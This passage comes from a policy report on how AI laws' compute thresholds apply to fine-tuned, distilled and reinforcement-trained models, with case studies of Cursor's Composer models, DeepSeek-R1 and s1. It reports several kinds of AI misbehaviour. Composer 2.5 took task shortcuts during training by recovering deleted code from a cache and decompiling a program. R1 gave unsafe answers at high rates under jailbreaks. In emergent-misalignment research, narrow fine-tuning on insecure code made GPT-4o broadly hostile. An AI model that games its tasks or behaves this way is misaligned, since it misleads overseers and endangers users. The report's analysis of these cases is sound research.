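The laws are harder to apply if one company trains the model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a different company adds the 1.5 × 10^25. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold. Neither company has used that much. On the most natural reading, the result is a frontier model with no frontier developer. One could also argue that the original run counts towards the second company's total, because the definition of a frontier model includes that run regardless of who carried it out. Illinois leaves out the words about how much compute the person has used, which makes it easier to treat the second company as the developer.

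None of the three laws has anything like SB 1047's explicit duties for derivatives when someone makes small modifications to another company's frontier model. The original developer may still have to consider such changes, because all three laws define deploying a model to include making it available for others to modify, and a large developer has to assess foreseeable catastrophic risks from deployment.

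### Which operations belong in the total

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote before SB 53, when the main American threshold was in the 2023 executive order. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. Like Heim and Koessler, they argue against counting all fine-tuning, because most of it is small and too common to track. Developers also often fine-tune a model just to make it follow instructions or suit its users. At the end of 2024, the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than a million models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

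They would therefore count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one round or several. The figure comes from the scaling law in a 2022 paper on a model called Chinchilla, in which prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error in that paper's data varies by about 1% by chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos look for a fall of about 2%, to be 95% confident that an improvement is real. The compute needed, as a multiple of the original, is:

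0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

Unlike the Commission's one third, the 15% figure is derived from a scaling law. By the same formula, a third more compute lowers the error by about 4%. But the law describes how additional pre-training affects average prediction error, and a modification can leave that average almost unchanged while greatly improving one ability. Pistillo and Villalobos's own evidence includes examples of this. They plot the test scores of three families of fine-tuned models, one trained for mathematics, and note that fine-tuning can significantly affect narrow tasks. Fine-tuning used less than 10% of the original compute in all three families. They also cite a method that drastically improved performance with 0.1% to 1%. So 15% is better understood as a way to limit how many cases regulators have to review than as the point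 where new abilities appear.

One of their examples also confuses a ratio with a total. They write that, with a 15% minimum, models trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would come within the American threshold of 10^26. Such a model would need another 8.5 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, more than five times its original compute.

The states set no minimum amount of compute for a modification to count. SB 53 counts "any" later fine-tuning, and the word "other" before "material modifications" suggests that the legislature considered all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning material. Adding up the compute is little work for most developers, because only those close to 10^26 operations need an exact sum. SB 53 also counts computing "for" reinforcement learning, whether or not it directly updates the weights. This probably includes the compute a model uses to write its practice attempts.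 The European Commission's guidelines leave unclear whether that compute counts for models without systemic risk.

### Distillation

New York originally went further than California. The RAISE Act, as Hochul first signed it in December 2025, treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if the developer had spent at least $5 million on the distillation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The March 2026 amendment removed this rule, along with a requirement that a frontier model cost more than $100 million in compute, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). None of the three laws now mentions distillation, so a distilled model seems to be measured only by the operations used to train it, however much it learned from a larger model.

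Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for a saving of up to about tenfold when a developer distills a model from an existing one. A distilled model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could then count as if it had taken 2 × 10^26. But savings vary so much that a single multiplier, though simple to apply, would often be badly wrong. In one of their examples, a distilled model needed 50 times less compute. In another, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less, a saving of only 2.5 times. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that these estimates come from experiments that were not designed to measure savings.

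Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, suggest instead that a rule's purpose should determine which models it covers. Their *Scoping and Definitions Comments* advised a California working group on AI policy. If covering several similar models would only duplicate paperwork, they think a rule can cover just one. Rules meant to prevent particular uses or risks may not work unless they also cover derivatives and distilled models. The state laws fall between these two kinds of rule. Much of what they require is disclosure, but that includes assessments of catastrophic risk, and a distilled model may lack the safeguards of the model it learned from.

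Arnold and Bernardo also recommend pairing compute thresholds with capability tests. SB 53 does this in part by requiring large developers to set their own capability thresholds, but only for models that have already passed the compute threshold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 but warned that a threshold of 10^26 operations could miss some powerful models.

### "Substantially modified"

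Under all three laws, a frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can meet these requirements with a system card, the document commonly published with a new model, if it contains this information.

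None of the laws defines "substantially modified". Each requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they decide when a modification is substantial enough to need a report. Smaller frontier developers must also publish reports, but they do not need a framework, so they do not have to explain how they decide.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, does not use the phrase. The closest passage promises to update a model's report when there is reason to think its risks may no longer be acceptable, for example because its capabilities "materially change through further post-training". This promise applies only to models subject to the EU AI Act. OpenAI also says it may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model. The company evidently judges changes by function rather than compute,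 but it does not say how to measure a material change or when a modified model needs a new report in California.

When Anthropic announced its own framework, it proposed a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", again without defining the phrase. Both companies publish system cards for new models anyway, so the definition matters most when a developer updates a model without presenting it as new.

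Leaving the definition to developers can also make the law harder to enforce, because a vague criterion makes it harder to show that a developer broke it. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI disputed this and said that some of the language in its Preparedness Framework, an older safety policy, was ambiguous. That dispute was not about modifications, but a developer accused of breaking its own criterion for modified models could use the same defence.

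The phrase does not seem to have an official interpretation yet. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after, according to the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53. New York may interpret the phrase sooner, because its Department of Financial Services has broad powers to make rules under the RAISE Act. New York also requires large developers to describe their approach "in detail", words that California's law does not contain.

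Illinois sets no separate start date for the duty to publish reports on substantially modified models, so the duty appears to begin when the law takes effect in January 2027. Large developers do not have to publish a framework explaining how they apply that phrase until January 2028. Annual independent audits also start then, and auditors will be able to see unredacted documents. The auditors could catch a developer that ignores its own criterion, but the law gives them no standard for judging whether the criterion is good.

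## Cursor's Composer 2, a modification larger than the original training

On 19 March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes an AI code editor, released a programming model called Composer 2 and presented it as its own. Users soon found references to Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which lets anyone download its weights. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor then confirmed it had started from Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model had gone into the base. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor had access to Kimi under an authorised commercial partnership.

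### Nine times the threshold

If a quarter of the compute was Moonshot's and the rest was Cursor's, the modification used three times as much compute as the original training. That is nine times the European Commission's threshold of one third. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put typical fine-tuning at about 1% of pre-training compute, compared with about 300% for Composer 2.

Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026, built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. Cursor says its own training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute. The modification therefore used about 5.7 times as much compute as the original training (85 ÷ 15), which is 17 times the threshold.

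### What Cursor did to the model

Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two stages of training. The first was continued pre-training, which uses the same next-token method as ordinary pre-training but starts from a finished model. Cursor used a large dataset of mostly code, training mainly on passages of about 32,000 tokens, then on passages of up to 256,000 tokens so that the model could work with long files, and finally on a small set of specific coding tasks.

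In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model made several attempts at each programming task in a simulated Cursor session, where it could edit files, run commands and search the code. Cursor updated all the weights. It mainly rewarded good solutions, but it also rewarded clear communication and penalised wasted effort on easy requests. When the model began leaving long chains of reasoning in code comments, Cursor could add a reward to discourage this. The same training run therefore changed both what the model could do and how it tended to behave.

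Reinforcement learning sometimes only makes a model more consistent at tasks it could already solve occasionally. To check for this, Cursor measured both the average score and the best score from several tries. Both rose during training. This suggests the model learned to solve problems it had previously failed even with repeated tries, which is a change in capability.

To test how compute relates to the result, Cursor also ran a small experiment in which it gave a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, three different amounts of continued pre-training, followed by identical reinforcement learning. The versions that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards afterwards. For Composer 2 itself, prediction error on Cursor's private code fell in proportion to the logarithm of the training done, so each doubling of training reduced the error by roughly the same amount. Within a single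 recipe, more compute produced more change, though with diminishing returns. These results are little evidence of how two different recipes would compare.

### Before and after

Cursor tested Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 on the same three benchmarks. CursorBench uses tasks from the work of Cursor's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual uses reported software problems in several programming languages, and Terminal-Bench uses tasks done by typing commands. The table gives scores as percentages, including those reported by Kimi's developer and later results for Composer 2.5.

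| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5, tested by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, self-reported | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | None | 61.3 | Not comparable |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 73.7 | 79.8 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 61.7 | 69.3 |

The size of the measured change depends heavily on the benchmark and the baseline. On CursorBench the score rose by 25 points. On SWE-bench Multilingual it rose by 8.6 points over Cursor's own test of Kimi, but by only 0.7 points over Moonshot's figure. Someone who saw only the 0.7-point gain would conclude that quadrupling the total compute had almost no effect.

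The two Kimi scores differ partly because the software around a model, which gives it tools and instructions, affects how well it does. Cursor trained Composer 2 in its own software but Kimi was not trained there, so some of the gain on CursorBench may reflect familiarity with Cursor's tools rather than better programming. But that familiarity can't easily explain the rise on Terminal-Bench, which is about 11 points even when measured against Moonshot's own figure. On a set of tests for the web framework Next.js, Kimi scored 19% and Composer 2 scored 76%, according to the website Synopticon Research, which cites data published by the framework's developer.

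Composer 2.5 used about 1.9 times as much added compute as Composer 2, if Cursor counted both in the same way. It gained another 7.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 6.1 on SWE-bench Multilingual. On a harder version of CursorBench, Composer 2 scored 52.2% and Composer 2.5 scored 63.2%. *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that, besides adding compute, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks and a new method that gave the model feedback at the point where it had made a mistake.

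### Outside coding

There is much less evidence about Composer 2's abilities outside coding. The technical report tests only coding, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse at history, medicine or conversation in French. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) quotes Cursor co-founder Sanger as telling Bloomberg, "It won't help you do your taxes. It won't be able to write poems."

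That is weak evidence of lost ability. Sanger also said the model was trained exclusively on code, which cannot be true of the whole model because it began as a general-purpose one. Continued training on one subject can damage a model's other skills, but it can also leave many intact, and a company may describe a product by its intended use. Giving Kimi K2.5 and Composer 2 the same general tests would settle whether Composer 2 lost ability.

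Composer 2 clearly meets the Commission's test of significant change on capability, at least in coding. Its generality may have decreased, but coding scores don't show whether it did.

If Cursor had made Kimi narrow enough, it would have changed the model drastically yet had no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. The European Commission counts code as text, so its indicative criterion treats a code-writing model of this size as general-purpose. But a model that meets the criterion can still be too narrow to be general-purpose, like the Commission's speech transcriber. Composer 2 probably isn't that narrow, because it also answers questions, writes plans and analyses data, and it started with Kimi's general training.

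The effect on risk is also unclear. A better programmer may be more useful to someone planning a cyberattack, but the coding benchmarks do not measure this. Composer 2.5 showed some worrying behaviour during training. In one exercise, Cursor removed a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model instead found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted part of the code. In another case, it decompiled a program to reconstruct an interface it needed. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring tools. The shortcuts support the Commission's argument that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee the effects of such a large modification, because Cursor, not Moonshot, designed the tasks that led to them.

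### Would the total pass 10^25?

The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot's compute counts toward Composer 2's total, because paragraph 121 of the guidelines requires a developer who starts from existing weights to include the compute used to train them. The section on modifiers does not address a base model below 10^25 FLOP that modification takes above that threshold. But if Cursor is a provider, as the one-third criterion indicates, the ordinary presumption should apply to the combined total.

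Kimi K2.5 is a "mixture of experts" model, so it uses only about 32 billion of its 1.04 trillion parameters for each token. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D should therefore use the 32 billion active parameters, which gives 1.92 × 10^11 FLOP per token. The number of training tokens is the main unknown, so the table shows three assumed values. The table multiplies the base compute by 4 for Composer 2 and divides it by 0.15 for Composer 2.5.

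| Assumed tokens for Kimi K2.5 | Kimi K2.5 (FLOP) | Composer 2 total | Composer 2.5 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 trillion | 1.9 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 15 trillion | 2.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^25 | 1.9 × 10^25 |
| 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

Composer 2 passes the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP if Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 on more than about 13 trillion tokens, and Composer 2.5 passes it if Moonshot used more than about 8 trillion. These are not extreme amounts, since two of the small models in the Commission's annex used 36 trillion. Kimi K2.5 itself would need about 52 trillion to pass the threshold. Cursor therefore quite likely turned a model below the threshold into one above it.

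With 15 trillion tokens, though, modest changes in the assumptions could reverse the result for Composer 2. If the base contributed 30% of the compute rather than 25%, the total would be 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold. The total also depends on whether the compute used to generate the model's practice attempts counts. Generating a token takes two operations per weight and training on it takes six, so generation took about a quarter of the reinforcement-learning compute if Cursor trained on every attempt. In the extreme case where all of Cursor's compute went on reinforcement learning, leaving generation out would reduce the total to 9.4 × 10^24.

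If Cursor contested the presumption, it would struggle to show that Composer 2 falls short of the most advanced models at coding, because Cursor advertised the model as frontier-level. On CursorBench, Composer 2 scored above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (58.2%) and slightly below OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (63.9%). Cursor would have a better case if tests showed that the model was weak at everything other than coding.

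The guidelines predate Composer 2 by eight months and name no commercial models, so classifying it means applying their general terms. The American state laws are easier to apply. Both Composer models are well below 10^26 operations under any of the three assumptions, so a modification several times the size of the original training does not create a frontier model under these laws.

### Growing budgets

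The Commission expected modifications to use more compute over time, and Cursor's have. For Composer 1.5, the predecessor of Composer 2, the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold, according to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026). Composer 2 added continued pre-training, and Composer 2.5 nearly doubled the added compute. One company's models don't establish a trend, but they show that a modifier can cross the one-third threshold by a wide margin without being one of the largest AI developers.

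This growth may also take companies outside the rule. A company that can afford several times the original training compute may prefer to train its own model, which makes it an ordinary provider. When Cursor released Composer 2.5, it was already training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, using ten times as much total compute. If that means ten times Composer 2.5's total, the new model would exceed 10^26 operations under all three assumptions above.

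A modifier can also become part of the company that owns the base model. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* reports that SpaceX bought Cursor for $60 billion in 2026. If Cursor's staff continue training one of SpaceXAI's Grok models, the Commission would probably treat the work as part of that model's lifecycle, however much compute it takes. Composer 2.5 is different because Moonshot still owns its base model.

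### Checking the ratio from outside

The figure of one quarter comes from a social media post that Robinson, a Cursor executive, wrote while the company was facing criticism for hiding its use of someone else's model. Robinson therefore had a reason to stress how much of the work was Cursor's, whereas a company trying to avoid a provider's duties would have a reason to understate its share. The technical report gives neither the number of tokens nor the total FLOP, so readers cannot recalculate the share.

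It is also unclear what Robinson was counting. The Decoder reported the quarter as a share of pre-training, but the post, as quoted in techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026), refers to "compute spent on the final model". Compute could mean operations, chip-hours or money. Cursor used Nvidia's B300 chips and low-precision arithmetic, both of which increase the number of operations a chip can do per hour. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision. If Robinson compared chip-hours and Moonshot used slower chips, Cursor's share of the operations would be higher than three quarters.

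These doubts hardly affect the one-third criterion. Composer 2 would fall to the threshold only if the base accounted for 75% of the compute instead of 25%, or if we left out eight ninths of Cursor's compute. But the same doubts could easily affect whether the model is above 10^25. A company's rough statement is therefore good enough when a modification is far from a threshold, but much less useful near one.

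Cursor does not publish Composer's weights, and even if it did, nobody could tell from them how many operations the training took. The technical report says that after each step of reinforcement learning, the changes to this trillion-parameter model compressed to a few gigabytes, so a great deal of computation can go into small adjustments.

Outsiders may not even know which base model to compare with. When Cursor released the first Composer in October 2025, one of its researchers avoided saying whether it was built on an existing open model (Willison, 2025). For Composer 2, Moonshot knows how much compute the base took, Cursor knows how much it added, and Fireworks AI, which generated the practice attempts on its servers, knows part of Cursor's figure. The Commission can demand this information from providers, but it first needs a reason to ask. In this case the first clue came from users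 who noticed the base model's name.

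## DeepSeek-R1, a large gain in reasoning from a small share of compute

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, is a reasoning model, meaning that it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. DeepSeek made it from its own general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and published enough about both to compare them. Turning the base model into R1 took about a twentieth of the computing time that had gone into the base model, but raised its score in a mathematics contest fivefold. By comparison, Cursor used three times the original compute to turn Kimi K2.5 into Composer 2.

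### Training on marked answers

DeepSeek began with an experimental version, R1-Zero, which it trained by reinforcement learning alone. The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that a program could check the answers to the training questions, which included mathematics problems with known results and programming tasks with tests. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. An answer earned one reward for being correct and another for keeping the working separate from the final result. Nobody showed the model how to solve the problems or marked its working.

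The training method then scores each of the 16 answers by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's own reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and answers with negative scores less likely. Suppose 4 of the 16 are correct, and count only the reward for correctness. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct answer scores about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already answers correctly some of the time.

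Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a 30-problem contest for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became much longer, although DeepSeek never rewarded length. Words such as "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. The model hardly used "wait" early in training, but after about step 8,000 it often used the word when rechecking its work. Scores and answer lengths both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length. Part of the gain therefore comes from the extra computation the model now does on every question, which is not part of training compute.

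R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its writing on ordinary subjects was poor. For R1, DeepSeek started again from V3-Base, fine-tuned it on a few thousand readable examples, and then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 more examples, a quarter of them unrelated to reasoning, and fine-tuned V3-Base on those. A final round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies.

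### GPU-hours and operations

A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the base model took 2,664,000 GPU-hours of pre-training and another 119,000 to prepare it for long texts. DeepSeek published R1's cost only later in 2025, in material accompanying the version of the paper in the journal *Nature*, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours, the fine-tuning data 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000, on the same type of chip. The share is:

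147,000 ÷ 2,783,000 ≈ 5.3%

At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is $294,000 on top of about $5.6 million. Both totals leave out preparatory experiments.

The share of operations is smaller. V3-Base uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. R1-Zero generated 512 answers per training step, or 5.3 million in all. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that generating and training on each token took about eight operations per active parameter, and that the average answer was about 4,000 tokens long. At those values, R1-Zero's training took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of the pre-training figure. If the answers averaged 10,000 tokens, the share would be 0.5%.

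The two measures differ because a GPU-hour counts the time a chip is in use, no matter how little it calculates. In pre-training, a model processes long passages at once, and Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's chips ran at about 23% of their peak speed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its answers one token at a time, and some chips stand idle until the longest answers are finished. By the estimates above, the chips that trained R1-Zero averaged only 1% to 3% of peak speed.

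Epoch AI estimated the compute at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly 20% of V3's pre-training, and people still quote that figure. Epoch assumed 65,536 answers per step because DeepSeek had not yet disclosed the real number. The chips could not have done 6 × 10^23 operations in 101,000 hours even at full speed.

The European Commission's one-third rule would not apply to DeepSeek, because it was modifying its own model. If another company had done the same work, its threshold would have been about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if the work's share of operations were as high as its share of GPU-hours, the company would have needed six times as much training to reach that threshold. The work would also have stayed below the 15% minimum that Pistillo and Villalobos proposed for counting fine-tuning.

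### What changed and what did not

The table compares the base model with R1-Zero, R1 and the ordinary chat version of V3, which DeepSeek also made from V3-Base. The figures are percentages, except for the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating for competitive programmers.

| Test | V3-Base | V3 (chat) | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, mathematics | 15.6 | 39.2 | 77.9 | 79.8 |
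| Codeforces, programming contests | None | 1134 | 1444 | 2029 |
| GPQA Diamond, advanced science | None | 59.1 | 75.8 | 71.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | None | 42.0 | 43.2 | 49.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 87.1 | 88.5 | 88.8 | 90.8 |
| DROP, reading comprehension | 89.0 | 91.6 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| C-Eval, general knowledge in Chinese | 90.1 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 91.8 |
| IFEval, following format instructions | 58.6 | 86.1 | 46.6 | 83.3 |

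Scores on general knowledge and reading comprehension changed by less than four points between V3-Base and R1. They were already near 90%, so they had little room to rise. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the knowledge test, R1 gained almost 20 points. R1 was only modestly better than V3 at software repair. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking the results takes so long. R1-Zero became worse than its base model at following instructions, and R1 recovered that ability only after DeepSeek trained it to follow instructions as well.

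The mathematics gain is unlikely to come from memorised answers. On the 2025 contest, which took place after the cut-off for V3's pre-training data, R1 solved 11.3 of 15 problems on average and V3 solved 3.3.

R1 also gave unsafe answers more often than V3 in DeepSeek's own safety tests. Without the external filter the company uses in its online service, the rates were 17.6% for V3 and 25.2% for R1. When the testers added jailbreaks, instructions designed to get around a model's safety training, the rates rose to 36.4% for V3 and 85.9% for R1. DeepSeek adds that better reasoning can make a dangerous plan more workable. A modifier who made a model both better at reasoning and more likely to give unsafe answers would have a hard time arguing that neither capability nor systemic risk had changed significantly, even if the modification used only a small share of compute.

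### A thousand worked examples

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less compute. They collected about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had Google's Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well presented, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, on these. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs, or about 7 GPU-hours, which would cost about $14 at the price DeepSeek assumed.

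The model's AIME 2024 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15. Its score rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on a set of 500 mathematics problems, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond. The researchers reached 56.7% on AIME by also making the model continue thinking when it would otherwise have stopped. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) attributes most of this method's apparent benefit from longer thinking to runs in which the method cut answers short. The rise to 50.0% does not depend on that method.

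Even at full speed, the chips could have done only about 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time. If the base model had trained on one trillion tokens, a fifteenth of V3's total, its original compute would still be 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, and the modification would be about 0.01% of that.

The researchers also varied the data and found that the choice of examples affected scores much more than the amount of compute did. When they chose the 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, AIME scores were around 30% lower on average. Training on all 59,000 examples took far more compute but improved scores only a little.

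### New abilities, or old ones drawn out?

A good defense of compute as a measure is that the base models may already have been able to reason, and the later training only got them to do it reliably. If so, pre-training would deserve most of the credit, and the small share of compute would correspond to a small change.

DeepSeek concludes that pre-trained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning. V3's pre-training data contained a lot of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) similarly concludes from the s1 result that the ability to reason was latent in the pre-trained weights. The s1 data supports this. By the researchers' own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 worked examples reached the right answer, so the examples can't have helped mainly by supplying correct mathematics.

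The small amount of information in the rewards supports the same conclusion. Marking an answer right or wrong conveys at most one bit, so the marks on R1-Zero's 5.3 million answers conveyed less than a megabyte. For tasks that take a million tokens, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that reinforcement learning provides about a millionth as much information per operation as pre-training. This little information may be enough to select among methods the model already has, but it seems very little for teaching new ones. The argument isn't conclusive, though, because programs that play Go have discovered new strategies from wins and losses alone.

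Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, gave models many tries at each problem to test whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time usually fails on one try, but over 128 tries it has a 1 − 0.98^128, or about 92%, chance of succeeding at least once. If reinforcement learning adds new abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however many tries both get.

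Researchers compared Qwen and Llama models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, using mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems when given a single try, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of tries. On one mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, the single-try score rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 tries fell. Training had made the model more reliable on some problems, but it no longer solved others that it had occasionally solved before.

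Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on the AIME problems it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for five of the six problems they could judge. They also found that a base model assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked this on only two problems.

Yue and colleagues did not test R1 or R1-Zero, and the models they used were small by current standards. They leave open whether more reinforcement learning would take a model beyond what its base model can do, but suggest that longer training and multi-step tasks might.

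Later work supports that possibility. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, contrary to Yue and colleagues, that reinforcement learning can extend reasoning beyond the base model when the training follows a curriculum. This is plausible because a problem on which all 16 answers fail is useless at first, but can become useful once the model has learned to solve easier ones. The rise in Composer 2's best-of-several scores is also evidence against a fixed ceiling, though several tries is far fewer than 256 and Cursor had first given the model more pre-training. How much reinforcement learning can add may depend on what the model did not learn in earlier training, so *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) studies the stages together.

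The s1 model is a different case, because it learned from Gemini's answers. Yue and colleagues found that a small model distilled from R1 beat its base model however many tries the two were given, so distillation can add abilities. But that model was trained on about 800,000 examples, and the result may not hold for s1, which used 1,000.

### Whether the distinction matters for risk

An ability that appears once in a hundred tries is nearly useless to most users, because they cannot tell which answer is right. Taking a majority vote doesn't solve this. Muennighoff and colleagues gave the original Qwen model up to 64 votes per question, and it still scored below s1. Reliability matters even more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time completes ten steps in a row in about 0.1% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time does so in about 60%. Someone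 assessing the risk of R1 should therefore treat it as far more capable than V3-Base, wherever the ability came from.

The distinction matters more when a user can check answers automatically. An attacker looking for a way into a computer system can run each attempt and keep the one that works. The base model may already be dangerous when used by such an attacker, and reinforcement learning mostly saves the attacker time and money.

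It also affects who should do the testing. If a few dollars of fine-tuning can bring out an ability, the original developer can do that fine-tuning before release. If it doesn't, testing the released base model with one try per question can badly understate what people will soon be able to do with it. The Commission doesn't specify how many tries a model should get in its test of a "significant change" in capabilities, and whether R1 meets that test might depend on the number.

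### A growing share

Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing in the month of R1's release that all companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning, but were working quickly to raise this to hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. Epoch AI estimates that reinforcement learning for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of the compute used to pre-train its base model, and that the figure for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning was less than 0.01%. In mid-2025, according to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, labs were still generally spending much less on reinforcement learning than on pre-training.

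Reasoning training was already growing fast, though. OpenAI trained its o3 model with ten times as much compute as o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI takes this figure to refer to reasoning training alone. Epoch calculated that, at that pace, reinforcement learning would reach the scale of the labs' total training compute in perhaps a year, and then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Most leading labs disclose too little to check this, but some companies do publish figures. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), the Chinese developer MiniMax used about 258,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning for its M1 model. That is 1.8 times R1's total. Cursor added much more compute to its Composer models, though part of it was continued pre-training.

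Under the one-third rule, this growth matters only for outside modifiers. More of them should cross the threshold, but probably after most of the improvement has happened. Epoch AI observes that mathematics and coding scores rise roughly with the logarithm of reinforcement-learning compute. If so, increasing that compute from 0.3% to 3% of the original compute raises scores about as much as increasing it from 3% to 30%, and a modifier could do both without reaching a third.

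The threshold, a third of the original model's training compute, may also rise. If a developer uses as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training, and all of it counts, a modifier can use twice as much compute before reaching the threshold as it could if only pre-training counted. Reinforcement learning also uses chips so inefficiently that a modifier working at R1-Zero's rate would need roughly three to seven times V3's entire pre-training time to perform a third as many operations.

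Many modifiers will not need that much compute, because they can copy the result. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 800,000 examples it had made for R1 (about 4.3 billion tokens), going through them two or three times. That model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 without any reinforcement learning.

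## Narrow fine-tuning that changed a model's general conduct

DeepSeek-R1's training used a small share of the original compute and mainly improved the model's abilities. Far less training can make a model behave much worse while leaving its abilities almost unchanged. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots trained to write insecure computer code began giving hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers, who first reported this in February 2025, call it "emergent misalignment". A misaligned model behaves in ways that conflict with human values or with what its developers intended.

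### Insecure code and hostile answers

The main experiment fine-tuned GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's chat models, on 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for help with a programming task, and the assistant replies with code that contains a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. After this training, the model wrote insecure code for more than 80% of new programming tasks, as the researchers expected.

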